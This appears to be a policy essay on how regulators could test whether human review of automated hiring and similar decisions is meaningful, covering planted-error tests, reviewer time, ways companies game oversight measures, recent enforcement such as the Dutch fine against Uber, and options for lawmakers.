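A very low rate is still a good reason to investigate, particularly if other evidence shows that the software makes frequent mistakes. Careful recruiters can estimate those mistakes directly by re-reading a random sample of the rejections the reviewer confirmed. If they re-read 100 of the 396 and judged five to be wrong, the best estimate would be about 20 wrong rejections among the 396. The reviewer would then have caught at most four of roughly 24 wrong rejections. But re-reading is slow, and two careful recruiters may disagree on an open question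 such as whether an applicant is suitable for a job.

### Testing with planted errors

A company can avoid some of that disagreement by planting errors in cases where it already knows the right answer. For example, it can take applications that clearly deserve an interview, attach a false "reject" from the software, and slip them into the reviewer's queue. Researchers similarly planted bad advice in the trial with doctors.

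Suppose the company plants 100 such errors and the reviewer catches 15, a rate of 15 per cent. Wilson's formula, a standard way to allow for chance in a sample, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 9 to 23 per cent. If the company repeated the test many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the reviewer's true catch rate about 95 per cent of the time. An enforcer could confidently reject a claim that the reviewer catches half of all mistakes, but could not tell a true rate of 12 per cent from one of 20 per cent. If the reviewer caught 3 of 20 errors in a smaller test, the rate would still be 15 per cent, but the interval would widen to about 5 to 36 per cent.

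The catch rate also makes the override rate more useful. If all four of the reviewer's changes were right, and the reviewer catches 15 per cent of mistakes, the software probably made about 27 mistakes that day and 23 of them reached applicants. The total could be from about 17 to 44 across the catch rate's interval, and that range doesn't allow for chance in the four changes themselves.

The test's reliability depends on how the errors are planted. A reviewer who finds 100 mistakes in one day will suspect a test, so the company might plant five a day for 20 working days. The mistakes should be about as hard to spot as the software's real ones, which the company could learn about from successful appeals. The tester must also count how many correct rejections the reviewer reverses, since someone who reverses everything will catch every planted error. The applications should be fictitious,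 so that a missed error doesn't harm a real person.

Reviewers' stated confidence and counts of what they do are unreliable measures of how well they review, though they are easier to collect. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, yet never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied a great deal. An inspector who saw only their activity logs would probably have thought they were doing well. The study was small, however, and checking code is different from reading job applications.

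Even a good planted-error test does not settle the legal question. A catch rate of 15 per cent is a breach only if the enforcer interprets the rule's purpose as catching errors and decides that 15 per cent is too low.

### Time, access to evidence and ways to cheat

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports a theory that an overseer is effective only if they have "causal power", "epistemic access", "self-control" and "fitting intentions". Roughly, the person must be able to change the result, know enough to judge it, be in a fit state to act on that knowledge, and want to do the job properly. The override function affects causal power. Time and access to evidence mostly affect epistemic access, caseload mostly affects self-control, and pay and targets mostly affect intentions.

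A person reading at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute can read fewer than 300 words in 72 seconds, which is less than most CVs contain. That alone does not prove a breach, since some files need only a quick check. The enforcer should compare the reviewer's time with what a careful person needs for the same kind of file. The enforcer should also look at individual files as well as the average, because a reviewer who averages 72 seconds could have spent about that long on every file, or an hour on four files and about 65 seconds on each of the others.

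To assess access to evidence, the enforcer needs to know whether the reviewer opened the application, and whether that was before or after seeing the score. Colorado's August draft required a record of the primary evidence *available* to a reviewer. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student whose comment on the later October draft appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asked for records, made at the time, of what the decision-maker actually *considered*. Thornhill's version would be much more useful in a dispute, because the score-checker had all 400 applications available, and a record of that would not show whether the score-checker opened any of them.

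Companies and reviewers can game every one of these measures.

| Measure | How to game it | A check on the gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Set a quota of changes, which reviewers fill with borderline cases | Re-read a random sample of both changes and confirmations |
| Time per file | Leave files open, or make the "confirm" button wait | Look for identical times, and for files in which nobody scrolled down |
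| Files opened | Have the software open every application automatically | Require a short reason that refers to something in the application |
| Written reasons | Paste stock phrases, or have AI write them | Search for repeated wording, and question the reviewer about a few files |
| Planted errors | Plant obvious mistakes, or warn reviewers about the test | Let an outsider choose the files and the dates |

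An enforcer who used several of these measures together would make cheating expensive, perhaps more expensive than reading the applications.

These tests suit a rule meant to catch errors or to have each case considered individually. If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, the enforcer should test the appeals instead. In one of Thornhill's examples, an employer rejects an applicant because its records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve. A tester could submit an appeal with proof of the missing eight months and see whether anyone corrects the record and reconsiders the rejection.

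### Fair notice, cost and competence

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over the deactivation of drivers' accounts. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists two legal grounds, Article 22 and the duty to inform people when collecting their data.

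Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", but did not say what the human should have achieved. The omission hardly matters where software suspended accounts by itself, as the authority says it could. But the quick reader's employer could fairly complain if it first learned the purpose of the review from a decision to fine it.

British companies have a similar complaint. The UK's test of meaningful involvement took effect in February, yet on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Until the final guidance appears, the ICO could reserve fines for conduct that fails the test on every reading, like the score-checker's, and tell companies in doubtful cases to change their process.

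Langer and colleagues expect uncertainty about compliance to be hardest on businesses too small to afford a compliance department, and say it may stop some of them from using AI. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 1 per cent of small businesses and 10 per cent of large ones reported making automated decisions. On these figures, expensive tests would fall mostly on large firms. But businesses classified themselves in that survey, and the ICO's recruitment inquiry found that most employers had classified themselves wrongly.

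The planted-error test does not suit a small firm. With five errors planted in every 400 files, a firm that rejects 40 people a month would need nearly 17 years to plant 100. It would make more sense for the firm to write a sentence or two on each rejection, and an enforcer could read a year's worth in a day or so.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, wants the amount of review that is "commercially reasonable" in Colorado to depend on a company's size, its costs, the supply of qualified reviewers and the volume of decisions. Size and cost are fair considerations, but volume is a weaker reason for doing less review, because a company that rejects 8,000 people a month also saves more by using software and harms more people if the software is wrong.

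Regulators may not be able to run such tests well. Few are likely to have many staff who design behavioural studies, and Laux and Ruschemeier expected that re-enacting a review as an experiment would usually cost too much. Planting errors in ordinary work is cheaper because the reviewers are already doing their jobs. Reviewing 100 extra files at 72 seconds each takes two hours. Preparing believable files takes much longer, and someone still has to judge whether they are fair. A regulator could make the company pay an outside tester, but a tester who hopes for repeat business has a reason to plant easy mistakes. Companies should also be able to object that a test is too expensive before it becomes binding. In Colorado, anyone can request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of a proposed rule's publication, according to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology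 & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### Whether judges should choose a purpose at all

Ranking the purposes of human review is a policy decision, and critics of purposive interpretation will say that judges should leave it to legislators. When the rule is read in the order described above, many cases end before anyone has to rank the purposes, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

If an enforcer declines to choose a purpose and decides every doubtful case for the company, the rule will in practice require only the cheapest review that fits its words, a standard that legislators didn't vote for either. Whether an enforcer should choose a purpose depends on its powers. Colorado's attorney general and British ministers have express powers to fill in the meaning of human review, so they have a good claim to choose one, as long as they do it openly. A court without such a mandate, or a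 regulator that can only issue guidance, should be more cautious. It can enforce what the words require on any reading, and whatever serves all the supported purposes, and leave the rest to the legislature. The drawback is that a company whose reviewer reads quickly will often win.

### What lawmakers could write instead

Legislators could spare enforcers most of this work by stating the purpose in the rule, though it would have to be more specific than the general aim in the EU AI Act. For example, a rule could say, "A person must read each application before the employer rejects it, in order to find applicants whom the software has wrongly rejected." A court could then judge a reviewer who reads quickly by the mistakes that reviewer found, without consulting recitals or drafting history. If the legislature also wanted applicants to have a hearing, it could add that aim and say which takes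 priority when the two conflict.

A bill that states its purpose may lose votes, because legislators with different aims can all support a vague one. The stated purpose may also become outdated as software improves, so lawmakers might set a date on which they must reconsider it.

Another option is to require proof that oversight works before anyone uses the system, as Green favours for government agencies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, likewise holds that effective oversight requires a means of evaluating it. A statute could require a planted-error test with the company's own reviewers and set a pass mark. If the mark were half of the planted errors, a reviewer who caught 15 of 100 would clearly fail, since even the top of the interval is 23 per cent. The mark would be a policy choice, but an elected legislature would make it, and companies would know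 it in advance.

A test before launch measures reviewers who are fresh and know that the result matters. Months of routine may make them less careful, so the law would have to require further tests. Langer and colleagues leave open how often. Lawmakers would also need to tie the approval to the conditions of the test. Otherwise a company could pass with reviewers who handle 60 files a day and then give them 400.
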